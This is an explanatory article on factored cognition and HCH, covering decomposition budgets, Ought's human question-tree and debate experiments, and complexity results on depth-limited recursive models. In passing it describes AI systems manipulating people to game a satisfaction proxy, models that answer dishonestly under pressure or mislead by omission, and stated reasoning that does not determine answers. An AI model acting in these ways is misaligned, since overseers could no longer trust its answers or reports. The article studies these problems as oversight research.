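# How limits on width, depth and number of calls affect systems that reason by decomposing questions

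## Factored cognition and the limits placed on it

Factored cognition is a way of answering a hard question by dividing it into small, mostly independent subquestions, which different people or separate calls to an AI model answer without seeing the whole problem. The text that a person or model can see while answering a subquestion is called the *context*. *Factored Cognition*, a primer from Ought, a non-profit research group that did much of the early work on the idea, presents it as a precondition for supervising the reasoning of language models, because people can only check steps that someone has made explicit. Any working system has a *decomposition budget*, a limit on how far it may divide a question. The budget may cap the number of subquestions, the number of levels, the total number of calls, the time, or the number of tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes).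 This limit affects how often the system is right and how much of its work people can check.

Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay on how to supervise AI systems, uses the example question "Should I take iron supplements?" Suppose a search has found three studies. One person takes the top question, the *root* of the tree, and asks a subquestion about each study: does it give someone like me a reason to take the supplement? Three other people each take one of these and divide it into three more questions. Are the participants similar to me? Is it a randomized trial? Is the risk of bias low enough? The nine people at the bottom, the *leaves*, answer by looking at the relevant page, without asking anyone else. Every point where someone works on a question is a *node*, so this tree has 13. Answers then travel back up. For example, a person who learns that study B is a careful randomized trial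 of teenage athletes reports that it is of little use to a sixty-year-old. The person at the root answers the original question by weighing three short verdicts, without having read any of the studies.

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, became interested in such trees because some answers are too big for anyone to judge as a whole. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of comparing two designs for a public transit system. No one person can take in everything relevant to the choice, and seeing how the system performs takes a decade. Developers could train a model on a quick substitute, such as reported satisfaction, but a model that optimizes hard for that number may end up manipulating the people who report it. The alternative is to split the comparison into usefulness, cost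 and risks, then split usefulness into capacity, reliability and the needs of particular riders, until each piece is small enough for a person to judge. Ought makes the same case for judging process rather than outcome, arguing that if people trust a result because each step was the right thing to do, they don't need an outcome measure that a system could game.

All this requires that hard questions can be divided into parts that can be answered separately, which is far from obvious. Christiano and colleagues tested their training method on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the questions. They say these tests give no evidence about whether people can decompose interesting real tasks, and they grant that solving pieces independently can be much less efficient than looking at a problem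 as a whole. Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a catalog of designs for such systems, describes a subtler worry. Even if every worker acts sensibly on what they see, the whole computation might still go wrong because nobody sees the whole problem. Checking steps one at a time would not catch this, since no single step would look like a mistake.

### The ideal with no limit

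Paul Christiano described the limiting case in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), a post that first appeared in January 2016. A man called Hugh has a question-answering machine. The machine answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had access to that same machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of Hugh, who can consult a copy of Hugh, and so on without end. Christiano named the process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment. (How much such a tree could compute is a question for complexity theory.)

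A reader of the post, Richard Kennaway, asked, "How does the recursion bottom out?" If Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, then a perfect copy of Hugh does the same, and nobody ever does any work. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that this strategy fails and described an alternative in which Hugh answers whatever he can himself and splits only what is too complicated. Someone trying to prove a conjecture might see that three lemmas would be enough and ask for each separately. The copy working on the first lemma might need three smaller ones, and eventually a copy gets something he can prove directly. Circles remain possible, where A depends on B, B on C, and C on A. Vaniver suggested that Hugh could pass down a depth counter, a number recording how many times the question had already been divided.

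The difficulty goes beyond wasted effort. Christiano conceded in the same discussion that when chains of questions need not end, the definition of HCH no longer picks out a single system. A commenter called cousin_it had imagined a "universal answer" so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it repeats it. A machine that always returns this text does satisfy the definition, since Hugh, having consulted it, would say the same. A depth limit removes the ambiguity. At the last level Hugh has no machine, so he must answer from what he knows or admit that he can't; his reply fixes what the level above receives, and so on up to the root. (The text might still arise if some Hugh at the bottom came up with it unaided, but it can no longer hold itself up.)

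A finite tree can still require more work than anyone could carry out. In the comments on the post, cousin_it asked what HCH could do if each person had one day and ten queries, with ten levels in total. That comes to 1,111,111,111 people, or roughly three million years of work. Christiano guessed that it could roughly "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if workers could pass around references to large bodies of text, and added that most people were less optimistic. cousin_it replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Nobody has run anything close to this, so the guess is untested.

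Ought described the practical problem using a function *f*(*x*, *n*), the answer to task *x* from a procedure that may consult a human worker at most *n* times. HCH is the case where *n* has no bound. A designer wants to know how *f* behaves when *n* is finite, and ideally that for any achievable quality of answer, some finite *n* is enough.

### Width, depth and call count

The size of a tree depends on two numbers. *Width* is the number of subquestions one node may ask, or the number of subagents that one AI agent may start. *Depth* is the number of levels of delegation below the root, so a system that never delegates has depth 0 and the iron tree has depth 2. The *call count* is the total number of times that the system consults a person or model in answering one root question. In a full tree of width *b* and depth *d*, where every node above the bottom asks all the subquestions it may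 and each node takes one call, the count is

1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^*d* = (*b*^(*d*+1) − 1) / (*b* − 1), for *b* greater than 1.

| Width | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 | 31 |
| 3 | 4 | 13 | 40 | 121 |
| 5 | 6 | 31 | 156 | 781 |
| 10 | 11 | 111 | 1,111 | 11,111 |

A limit of 40 calls allows a tree of width 3 to have exactly three levels below the root, but a tree of width 5 to have only two. Those two levels use 31 calls, and a third would bring the total to 156. The two trees have nearly the same number of leaves, 27 and 25, so if each leaf reads one page they cover about the same amount of text. A fact from a leaf passes through two intermediate summaries before it reaches the root in the narrow tree, and through one in the wide tree. However, the wide tree requires each person to combine five answers instead of three, and its leaf questions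 must be answerable after only two rounds of splitting.

Real systems can make fewer or more calls than the formula gives. In most trees, some branches finish early, which lowers the count. But a node often takes more than one call. If one worker splits the question and a second combines the answers, the full tree of width 3 and depth 3 takes 53 calls, because 13 of its nodes need two calls each.

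More calls also mean more chances of a mistake, as Ought points out. If each call is right 99% of the time, errors are independent and any error spoils the result, a 40-call tree gets everything right about 67% of the time and a 156-call tree about 21%. This model is pessimistic because a good parent call can discard an obviously wrong subanswer. Christiano and colleagues found a much smaller effect on toy problems. Their system asks a set number of subquestions per question, and a model learns to imitate the combined answers, so in later rounds one call to the model replaces a whole subtree. On a task that required applying the same shuffle repeatedly, accuracy fell slightly with each extra level, since a right answer at one depth depends on several right answers at the depth below.

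Imitation keeps the number of calls low (between 3 and 10 per question) while the effective depth grows. However, training discards the tree of steps that someone might want to inspect, and the finished model may reach its answers quite differently.

### Fixed and adaptive budgets

A *fixed budget* is a limit set before anyone sees the question, and it is the same for every question. An *adaptive budget* varies with the question, and the system itself, a rule or a learned policy may set it. *Interpretable Adaptive Sampling for LLM Test-Time Scaling* (2026) compares a version of a system that draws eight attempted answers for every problem with a version whose controller chooses how many to draw, up to eight. Zhai, Li and Xiao (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, formally state the aim as maximizing expected accuracy subject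 to a limit on *average* computation, so that computation saved on easy questions can go to hard ones. On a set of harder mathematics problems, their method raised accuracy by up to 12.8% in relative terms with the same average computation. These gains come from varying the computation used on a whole problem, so they don't show that a system can judge well how finely to divide one. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), a controller that misjudges difficulty may waste computation on easy inputs and stop too early on difficult ones, and this danger also applies to a system that decides how finely to divide a problem.

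In practice many budgets fix the total number of calls but let workers decide how to divide it. Ought describes a scheme in which the root starts with a total and hands out portions. Say a worker must multiply 351 by 5019 and has 12 calls left. She asks for 300 × 5019, 50 × 5019 and 1 × 5019, and allows up to four calls for each. The last one takes only one call, so she can still use the other three.

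Recent AI agents follow a similar pattern. In *Recursive Agent Optimization* (2026), an agent decides how many copies of itself to start and what to ask them, under explicit limits on depth and on the steps each copy may take. The system in *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) has a default depth limit of 3, meant to prevent unbounded growth. But a depth limit alone still allows a very large number of agents. If every agent started 100 others, a tree with three levels below the root would contain 1,010,101 agents.

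The choice between a fixed and an adaptive budget matters to the *overseer*, the person or weaker model that must decide whether to trust the answer. With a fixed budget of 40 calls at width 3, and one study per leaf, the overseer knows before reading anything that the system can't have consulted more than 27 studies. If the system sets its own budget and stops after five calls, the overseer must also judge whether stopping then was justified.

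### Accuracy, honesty, faithfulness and verification cost

*Accuracy* is whether the final answer is right. *Honesty* is whether what a system reports about its answer and its work matches what it has reason to believe. A system can have either without the other. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measured them separately by pressuring a model to say something false, then asking neutrally about the same fact to learn what it believed. Across 27 models from early 2025 and before, those trained with more computation held more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but were, if anything, less honest (−0.60). The distinction still applies, though those models are now old. The test counts only outright false statements, but a system with a limited number of calls can also mislead by omission. If the calls run out after two of the three iron studies and the root replies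 that "the evidence supports supplements", the reply may contain nothing false, yet it doesn't tell the reader that the third study was not examined.

A model's stated reasoning is *faithful* if it determined the model's answer. A model at the root could answer "yes" from memory and ignore the three subanswers it collected. *Iterated Decomposition* (2023) points out that when a model writes out its reasoning before answering (a chain of thought), nobody can verify from the text that the answer depended on it. Researchers can't observe the computation directly either, so they test behavior. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), a predictor uses a model's reasoning on one question to forecast its answer to a slightly altered one. A question tree allows a blunter test, in which researchers replace a subanswer with its opposite and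 check whether the root's answer changes.

*Verification cost* is how much of the system's work the overseer must inspect to judge the answer correctly. It can be far smaller than the work itself. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines it exactly for debates between two AI systems, as the number of bits a judge has to read, regardless of the transcript's length.

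A correct answer can be impractical to check. Suppose a system is asked whether the 21-digit number 2^67 − 1 is prime, and it gives each leaf a range of possible divisors to try. One leaf finds a divisor. If it passes up only the word "composite", the root correctly answers "no", but an overseer with pencil and paper has no practical way to confirm it. If the leaf passes up the divisor, the root can reply that the number is 193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287, which the overseer can confirm with one long multiplication. Both replies are equally accurate and use the same calls. For a prime number, this method gives the overseer no similarly easy check, because the answer depends on every leaf having searched its range properly.

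Even a short piece of work can be checked only by someone able to judge it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, gave a jury of three AI models some program code, another model's security analysis of it, that model's final answer and the reference answer. One analysis claimed that hidden null characters would make the program reserve too little memory. The jury accepted this claim, which is wrong because all the functions involved stop at the same character. Across three analyzed models, the jury marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. A stronger jury might well do better. In the user studies of *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who reviewed an AI agent's steps also missed small errors with large effects. A redesigned display that spelled out the agent's assumptions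 helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

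## Ought's question trees with time and size budgets

Ought had people answer the questions in its trees because the language models of 2018 and 2019 weren't good enough at open-ended reasoning. Andreas Stuhlmüller presented the design in a talk for Ought in spring 2018. Over the next two years, Ought and its collaborators tried several versions with different limits on how long people could work and how much they could read. The results were mostly discouraging, and researchers disagree about how much that matters.

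### Workspaces, pointers and a budget to divide

In Stuhlmüller's design, each question has a *workspace*, where one person works on it for a short time, such as 15 minutes. She can ask subquestions, open documents and write an answer. Each subquestion goes to a different person in a new workspace, who sees only that subquestion and whatever it refers to. The time limit is meant to do more than save effort, because someone who works on a problem for a week builds up an understanding that nobody else can inspect. If everyone leaves after 15 minutes, whatever the system has learned must be in the written questions and answers, where an overseer can read it and developers can train a model on it.

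Short written questions don't work well for large objects. A question about why a novel's protagonist crashed the car, for example, can't include the whole novel. Stuhlmüller's solution is the *pointer*, a label such as #1 that stands for a text of any length. A worker can open a pointer or pass it on unread, and answers can contain pointers too. Pointers also affect what a tree can compute in principle. A worker can pass on a novel quickly but can still read only as much of it as fits into 15 minutes.

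Each workspace also has a budget to share out, as in the multiplication example. In Mosaic, the web app Ought built for its experiments, the budget was an amount of time instead of a number of calls. A user spent it by working and could pass some of it on with each subquestion. Suppose the question about the novel starts with 120 minutes.

| Workspace | Minutes received | Minutes used there | Minutes passed on |
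|---|---|---|---|
| Why did the protagonist crash the car in #1? | 120 | 10 | 40 and 70 |
| Which chapter of #1 describes the crash? | 40 | 4 | 12 to each of three people |
| What does that chapter, #2, show about the cause? | 70 | 10 | 15 to each of four people |

Three of the seven people at the bottom skim a third of the book each. The other four read the crash chapter, each looking for one kind of cause: a fault in the car, drink, a quarrel, or intent. That uses all 120 minutes in ten workspaces. Suppose the driver was upset by a letter he opened 200 pages earlier. None of the four will find it, and the person who divided up the 70 minutes has no time left to assign another search. Although everyone did sensible work, the person at the root may well receive "he had been drinking", which is true but irrelevant. The person at the root could have kept 30 minutes in reserve, but only by making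 the first search less thorough.

### Spending the budget on the choice of method

Workers can also use part of the budget to decide how to divide the question. In Stuhlmüller's example, a worker first asks "What approach should we take to problem #1?" and receives a plan, #2. She then asks for the result of applying #2 to #1. Stuhlmüller claimed that a larger budget for the first question can radically change how the system approaches the second.

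A puzzle like those in one of the experiments below shows how this could happen. The task is to count the different sums of two or more positive whole numbers that come to 100. A worker with two minutes to suggest an approach might propose listing the sums and sharing out the list, but there are 190,569,291 of them, so no group of people would ever finish. Someone with more time might produce an almost entirely different tree by noticing that every sum using numbers up to *k* either contains *k* or doesn't. If it does, removing one *k* leaves a sum for a smaller total. The problem then reduces to filling in a table of about 10,000 entries, nearly all of them found by adding two earlier entries.

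This budget is strongly adaptive because the people in the tree decide its shape as they go. Stuhlmüller pointed out that they could go further and ask how to look for an approach. Ought also considered letting the system schedule its own workers by asking it which workspace to show to which user. However, a bad plan near the root wastes all the work done below it. An overseer who has checked every addition in the table must still judge whether using the table was the right approach.

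Stuhlmüller thought the hardest cases were problems that people solve only after learning new concepts over a long period. His example was an exercise halfway through a mathematics textbook. A reader who gets that far has solved many easier exercises and learned ways of thinking that make this one manageable. A tree of people who have never opened the book must replace all that with something written down, and Stuhlmüller said it wasn't entirely clear to him how. They could start by translating the relevant pages into explicit statements, so that workers could ask whether one statement implies another. He acknowledged that this resembled the hand-coded symbolic AI of earlier decades, which failed at this kind of task. He hoped the difference was that his trees could require an absurd amount of work in theory, because a trained model would eventually imitate their results without anyone running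 them in full.

Adding workers isn't enough to solve this problem. Ought asks readers to imagine handing tasks to 100 fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes and 100 assistants of its own. That is 10,101 people working about 2,525 hours in total, more than a year of full-time work. A good student could reach the middle of many textbooks in less time. But the people in the tree can build on each other's work only if they manage to write down what the student would have learned and remembered.

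### Trials with 90 seconds and ten minutes

By July 2018, Ought (2018) had tried the idea only informally, with one user at a time. In an update that December, Ought (2018) described seven one-hour sessions in Mosaic with 7 to 10 participants each, mostly on SAT reading questions (the SAT is the American college entrance test). Workers generally had 90 seconds per workspace, a tenth of the time in Stuhlmüller's example. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours this way, so the groups finished only a few of the questions they tried. Ought thought the groups could learn to solve such questions reliably with more practice and time.

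The time limit seems to have caused some of the trouble. Having only ninety seconds forced people to split questions up, but it also made them frantic, and Ought became more interested in limiting text instead, for example to 400 characters in and out of each workspace. Ought also added "oracles", people with full background information and no time limit, who answered the subquestions that seemed least informative about whether decomposition works. Participants hadn't settled whether someone should return minutes that her part of the tree can't use well or try to spend them all, which any system that divides its own budget also needs to decide.

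Ben Goldhaber and Owain Evans describe a looser test in *Solving Math Problems by Relay* (2020). Between September and November 2018, 103 volunteer programmers worked on 40 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that require some insight and a working program. Each player had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor before a new player took over. The volunteers worked for 48 hours in total and solved four problems.

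Players solved only four of the 40 problems, but their 48 hours of work averaged just 72 minutes per problem. Goldhaber and Evans estimated that one player working alone would need 20 to 90 minutes per problem. Fifteen problems had five players or fewer and so got at most 50 minutes of work. Even if nothing had been lost in passing work between players, many of these problems would probably have stayed unsolved. The experiment also included no rigorous comparison with people working alone, and Ought noted that some of the volunteers couldn't have solved such problems under any arrangement.

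Players lost a lot of work in the handovers. The longest chain had 41 players and took nearly seven hours of work. It failed at least partly because of a single wrong line of code, which nobody could find in ten minutes in a program that large. One participant described opening a ten-page document of earlier attempts with no clear next step, and sometimes needing the full ten minutes just to read. This player made the most progress when a predecessor had left a small job that didn't require understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

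Such short turns leave little time for new work. If catching up takes eight minutes of a ten-minute turn, only two remain. A 30-minute turn would leave 22, so tripling the length of each turn allows 11 times as much new work. Tripling the number of players instead would at most triple the new work, and would add less if the notes keep getting longer.

In one of the chains that went well, players built on each other's work and solved a problem called Prize Strings after three attempts. Another chain made 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by 0.00000001, which counts as unsolved. The relay is also a poor model of a question tree, because everyone works on the root problem and can see all the notes, and players don't have to create self-contained subquestions. Goldhaber later wrote that he couldn't tell whether the problems, the teams or the software were to blame, and that he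 didn't think there was much to conclude about the larger question.

### Using trees to check answers

According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the group switched in March 2019 from using trees to produce answers to using them to check experts' answers. Producing answers had required an enormous tree for any interesting task, and checking an answer is often easier than finding one, as with Sudoku.

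The new experiments limited both how much a judge could read and the width of the tree. A judge had to decide what a critic thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters, far less than the full review. Two experts who had read the whole review gave different answers, one honest and one deceptive. The judge could ask them up to six questions. Each question also got one honest and one deceptive answer, and a different judge had to choose between them in the same way. At the bottom of the tree, judges had to choose without asking any questions. The experts could not misquote the review, so quotations were the only evidence a judge could rely on.

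Ought reported that it hadn't shown this to work reliably. One tree, an extreme case, ran for more than two months without reaching an answer at the root, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people. A limit of six questions per judge does little to prevent trees this large, since two full levels already make 42 subquestions and a third would bring the total to 258. Ought's remedy was a variant in which the two experts agreed to follow only one path down the tree and to accept each other's answers everywhere else. This makes the work manageable but requires the honest expert to pick the path where the deception shows.

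William Saunders and colleagues at Ought (2020) then ran a more controlled experiment, in which experts built the whole tree in advance. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was very likely true or very likely false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." The expert supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotes. A second expert added quotes meant to undermine each step. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. A claim failed if any of its steps looked weak.

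Ought compared these trees with two simpler versions, in which judges saw either the claim alone or the claim with quotes for and against it. It numbers the three versions 0, 1 and 2 by their levels of argument, with the trees as 2. If depth is counted as levels of delegation, the trees have depth 1 and the two simpler versions have depth 0.

| What a judge saw | Depth | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Correct overall |
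|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 0 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 28 of 51 |
| The claim with quotes | 0 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 33 of 51 |
| One step of a tree with subclaims | 1 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 34 of 49 |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so the evidence helped somewhat. Delegation added almost no measurable improvement. With about 50 trees, chance can easily move these results by ten percentage points, and Ought says that the data don't show whether the last two versions differ. The trees also took about 32 judgments each, compared with seven for a claim with quotes. Some conditions favored the trees, since judges at the root could read up to 600 characters instead of 400, and the experts had instructions to write claims that suited trees with subclaims.

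Even these modest figures depend on choices the researchers made afterwards. At least four people judged each step, and they disagreed widely. The best rule for the trees rejected a claim if any judge gave any step less than about a 23% chance, which in effect let the most skeptical judge decide. With another reasonable rule, accuracy fell to 59%.

Using that second rule, the researchers found nine false claims that the method had accepted. In eight, the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One false claim was that a film was about high-school activists. The supporting quotes called the characters "kids" and "brats", but the review made clear in several places that they were immature adults. The second expert couldn't show this in a 200-character quote because the evidence for it was scattered across the text. Twelve true claims failed, half of them partly because the evidence was indirect.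 A critic may show over two paragraphs that a film is good without saying so in any one sentence. In both cases the judges needed a sense of the whole review, which the limit on reading was meant to prevent.

Ought hoped that a tree with five levels would do better, but it published no experiment testing this. Its later posts are about forecasting and then Elicit, an AI research assistant.

### What small human trees can prove

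In August 2022 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that results like these were predictable and should count heavily against building AI alignment on decomposition. He called his post a deliberately one-sided statement of his intuitions. He wrote that companies have strong reasons to divide intellectual work well but do it badly, as anyone who has worked in one knows. He would expect a business owner who knows what a contract should achieve and a lawyer who knows contract law to produce a worse contract together than one person who knew both. He saw the same problem in the relay, where a participant had told him that players kept repeating each other's work until somebody ignored the notes and solved the problem alone. Wentworth accepted that some problems divide well, as in assembly-line work, but argued that a scheme that relies on decomposition for everything needs nearly every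 subproblem to divide well, and that a single one that doesn't could ruin the result.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that he had expected the relay to go badly and still thought the approach could work. Before anyone had played, he had predicted that a relay would need more than 50 times as long as he would to solve a hard Project Euler problem, or over 1,500 players with ten minutes each, and would probably never solve it. The longest chain had 41 players. He thought a 45-minute problem was more feasible, though perhaps only because the fifth player would ignore the notes and solve it from scratch. In his view, the AI version differs in important ways. The workers would be copies of one model with the same aim, so office politics would largely disappear. Developers could prepare an elaborate working method once, and every copy would follow it. After 100 rounds of training,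 in which each agent can ask two subquestions, the system would approximate a tree of 2^100 agents and could use strategies that no human organization could.

Wentworth wasn't persuaded by the appeal to size. He argued that organizations tend to get worse as they grow, and that anyone could defend a failing method by saying it might work at some enormous scale. He also doubted that shared aims would help as much as Shah expected, since he had seen plenty of coordination problems in startups of about 20 people who basically wanted the same thing.

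The relay supports him on that last point. The players all wanted the problem solved and nobody gained from hiding anything, but they still lost hours to one bad line and to notes that nobody had time to read. These were failures to pass on information, and identical copies of a model could fail in the same way. The experiments provide much less evidence on the larger question. Shah predicted the failure in advance, so it can't count for much against his view. But if small trees can't refute the scheme, small successes such as Prize Strings can't support it either. Human trees also leave out a step that the very large version depends on, in which a trained model replaces whole subtrees with its own guesses.

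In the most testable part of his reply, Shah suspected that the relay players would have done much better with a method agreed in advance. Wentworth found this convincing and added that if so much depends on it, testing it on people should be a high priority. A useful test would give the same practiced team similar problems with turns of 10, 30 and 90 minutes, and have other people of similar skill solve them alone. Neither the relay nor Ought's trees included such a comparison, so we can't tell from them how much of the loss came from the time limit and how much from dividing the work at all.

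## What a depth limit rules out in theory

Theorists set aside the practical problems of Ought's trials by assuming that every worker does each small job perfectly. They then ask which problems a tree of these workers could solve. The answer depends heavily on how deep the tree can go and what other limits apply.

### Time, memory and three classes of problems

Complexity theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, *n*. The class *P* contains the problems that some program can solve in a number of steps no greater than a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Sorting a list is an example. *PSPACE* limits memory in the same way but does not limit time. *EXPTIME* (or EXP) allows an exponential number of steps, such as 2^*n*.

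A limit on memory is looser than the same limit on time because a program can reuse memory. In the board game Hex, each move permanently fills a cell, so a game on a board with *n* cells lasts at most *n* moves. To find out who wins with perfect play, a program can check the possible games one at a time, erasing most of its work as it goes. It never stores much more than one game, though it may have to check an enormous number of them. Go is harder because players remove captured stones, so a game can last for exponentially many moves. When the board can be any size, Go is among the hardest problems in EXPTIME.

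Every problem in PSPACE is also in EXPTIME. A program with 20 bits of memory has only about a million possible states (2^20), so if it runs for more steps than that, it has repeated a state and will loop forever. Mathematicians have proved that EXPTIME contains problems outside P. They generally believe that PSPACE is larger than P and smaller than EXPTIME, but they haven't proved either.

### What HCH could solve

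In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, Evan Hubinger (2020) worked out which complexity classes HCH and several related schemes can access. He replaced the person with an algorithm that can solve any problem in P and nothing harder. He also assumed an *optimal* model, one that answers every question exactly as the person would after consulting that same model. A scheme *accesses* a class if, for every problem in the class, the person has some strategy under which any optimal model always answers correctly.

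His first proof showed that HCH with plain written messages of limited length reaches PSPACE. The strategy works like the Project Euler relay, but without errors. It simulates a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes one cell of a long tape at a time according to a fixed table of rules. Each person receives a complete description of the tape, carries out one step, and passes the new description to the next copy. Whoever sees the machine stop reports yes or no, and everyone above repeats that answer. The messages stay short enough because a PSPACE computation never uses much tape. The tree has width 1, so it doesn't divide the problem, and its depth equals the number of steps, which may be exponential.

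The relay fails once the tape is too long to describe in one message. In a follow-up on July 22, 2020, Hubinger got around this and reached EXP by having copies ask about small pieces of the computation instead of passing all of it on. For example, a copy might ask, "What is in cell 12 after step 1,000,000?" Even if the computation takes 2^100 steps, a step number has only about 100 binary digits, so the question is short. A Turing machine changes only the cell it is reading, so the answer depends on a few facts about step 999,999: which cell the machine was reading, what state it was in, and what cell 12 contained. Other copies answer these questions by asking about step 999,998, and so on back to step 0, where the answer is part of the original input. The person at the root only has to ask what state the machine ends in.

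With pointers, like the ones in Ought's workspaces, HCH can solve every decidable problem, meaning every yes-or-no problem for which some program always finishes with the right answer. The relay works again because the tape becomes a chain of pointers. Each person opens the link at the current cell, changes it and passes on the chain, however long it is. The pointers must be tamper-proof, because a person who opens one link relies on the rest of the chain without checking it.

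None of these proofs limits depth, and a limit makes a large difference. If the depth is 3 and each person can ask up to *n* questions, the tree has at most 1 + *n* + *n*² + *n*³ people. Each does a polynomial amount of work, so one ordinary program could do all of it in polynomial time. The same holds for any other fixed depth. If depth can grow with *n*, the tree can analyze a game of Hex using one level per move, and it reaches PSPACE. It can't go further as long as depth stays within a fixed power of *n*, because a program could walk through the tree one branch at a time, storing only the current branch. So unless PSPACE and EXPTIME are equal, HCH needs more than polynomial depth to reach EXPTIME.

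### How much the proofs say about real systems

Accessing a class doesn't mean that the person could verify the answers, as Hubinger pointed out. In the strategy for EXP, an overseer can check any single answer by looking up one rule, provided that the answers just below it are right. But confirming the answer at the root this way means going all the way back to step 0, which may be 2^100 steps earlier. (Debate, which has a section of its own below, tries to shorten this search by having an opponent point to the mistake.)

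Rohin Shah, who defended large question trees against Wentworth, thought that the theorems don't directly apply to real systems, because trained models won't be optimal and people can't solve every problem in P. In the comments on *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, he gave the example of SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of either-or conditions can all be true together. Most experts think SAT is outside P, but Shah said he could solve any case with fewer than ten conditions. Multiplying a trillion numbers is in P, and he couldn't do it. He still thought the theorems were worth proving, just as he would trust a learning algorithm more if it provably worked under ideal conditions. He was less convinced by proofs that simulate Turing machines, because he didn't expect any of these schemes to work that way in practice.

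Another commenter argued that if nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P, then nobody can build the optimal model, so a safety argument that assumes an optimal model doesn't cover anything people will actually use. Hubinger accepted that such arguments may not carry over to real models, but he didn't think this necessarily counted against the schemes. He thought researchers would also need guarantees that hold for imperfect models. A fixed depth limit partly answers the objection, because a tree of limited depth can only solve problems in P. This removes the impossibility in principle, but the tree can still be impractically large. With *n* = 1,000, a tree of depth 3 can have a billion people at the bottom.

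### A model that calls itself

Context size often limits a language model more than time does. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026) proved in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* what a model with limited context could compute by delegating to copies of itself.

Their *recursive model* is an ordinary language model with two extra commands. When the model writes a *call* containing a subquestion, the system pauses the current context and starts the same model in a new one that contains only the subquestion. When the model writes a *return* containing an answer, the system deletes that context and adds the answer to the one that made the call, which then resumes. A new context can make its own calls, so the contexts form a stack in which only the top one is active.

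*Local space* is the length of the longest single context, and *global space* is the total length of everything in the stack. With five paused contexts of 1,000 tokens and an active one of 500, local space is 1,000 tokens and global space is 5,500. Only local space has to fit in the model's context window, because the system can keep paused contexts in ordinary storage.

Their theorems give the power of the model for a local space of *S* tokens, where *S* is large enough to hold the whole input. TIME(*S*) stands for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about *S* steps, and SPACE(*S*) for those that it can solve with about *S* cells of tape. (Yang and colleagues count the root as depth 1, so their numbers are one higher than those here.)

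| Depth | Power with local space *S* | Class if *S* is a fixed power of *n* | HCH with short messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Between TIME(*S*) and roughly TIME(*S*²) | P | P |
| Any fixed number from 1 up | SPACE(*S*) | PSPACE | P |
| Unlimited | TIME(2^O(*S*)) | EXPTIME | EXPTIME |

Here O(*S*) means *S* times some constant. At depth 0 the model never deletes anything, so it can write at most *S* tokens before its context is full, which gives it about *S* steps of reasoning. The upper bound is closer to *S*² because the model looks back over all the earlier tokens each time it writes a new one.

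At any depth from 1 up, the model can run for an exponentially long time, but unlimited depth lets it use exponentially more memory. Suppose a model has room for only 20 bits of notes besides the input. With a fixed depth, it can carry out a computation of about a million steps that needs only a small multiple of 20 bits of memory. With unlimited depth, the computation can use up to about a million cells of memory. The model never holds them all, because it can ask a copy what any cell contained, as in Hubinger's strategy for EXP.

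### Why one level of delegation only matches note-taking

A model can also save space without delegating. When its context is nearly full, it writes a summary, deletes everything else and continues from the summary. Yang and colleagues proved that no method of managing a single context can do better than SPACE(*S*), which summarizing achieves.

The proof for depth 1 shows why delegation adds nothing here. A child simulates a Turing machine until its context reaches a set length. It then returns a summary of the tape as a new call, which the root passes to a fresh child. Because the root only relays these calls, the two contexts together do exactly what one model would do if it regularly summarized its own context. The root must also discard each call after making it, or its own context would eventually fill up.

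Adding levels doesn't help in theory as long as their number is fixed. At depth 5, the stack never holds more than six contexts, or 6*S* tokens, which would all fit in a single context six times as long. Complexity classes ignore such constant factors, so a limit of 1 and a limit of 50 give the same class. In practice, a factor of six can matter a lot.

Yang and colleagues also proved that better software around the model doesn't raise these limits. Even with several specialized agents, outside tools, and any fixed set of rules about when to delegate, a system can solve only problems in SPACE(*S*) at a fixed depth and TIME(2^O(*S*)) at unlimited depth, as long as the tools aren't too powerful in themselves.

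With the same fixed depth limit, HCH stays in P but the recursive model can reach PSPACE, because each person in HCH has limited time and can ask only so many questions, whereas the recursive model's root can keep starting new children for an exponentially long time. If the recursive model's total number of calls also had to stay within a fixed power of *n*, it would be limited to P. An overseer who knows only that a system has a depth limit of 1 therefore knows rather little about what it could compute, since the number of calls matters at least as much as the depth.

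### Exponential depth and perfect steps

The strongest theorem allows unlimited depth, which is extreme. One of Yang and colleagues' two proofs uses a strategy close to Hubinger's, and its depth grows in proportion to the number of steps in the computation. An agent system with a default depth limit of 3, like the one described earlier, could trace back only about three steps this way. It can do much more within each context, but that relies on the abilities of a single context rather than on depth.

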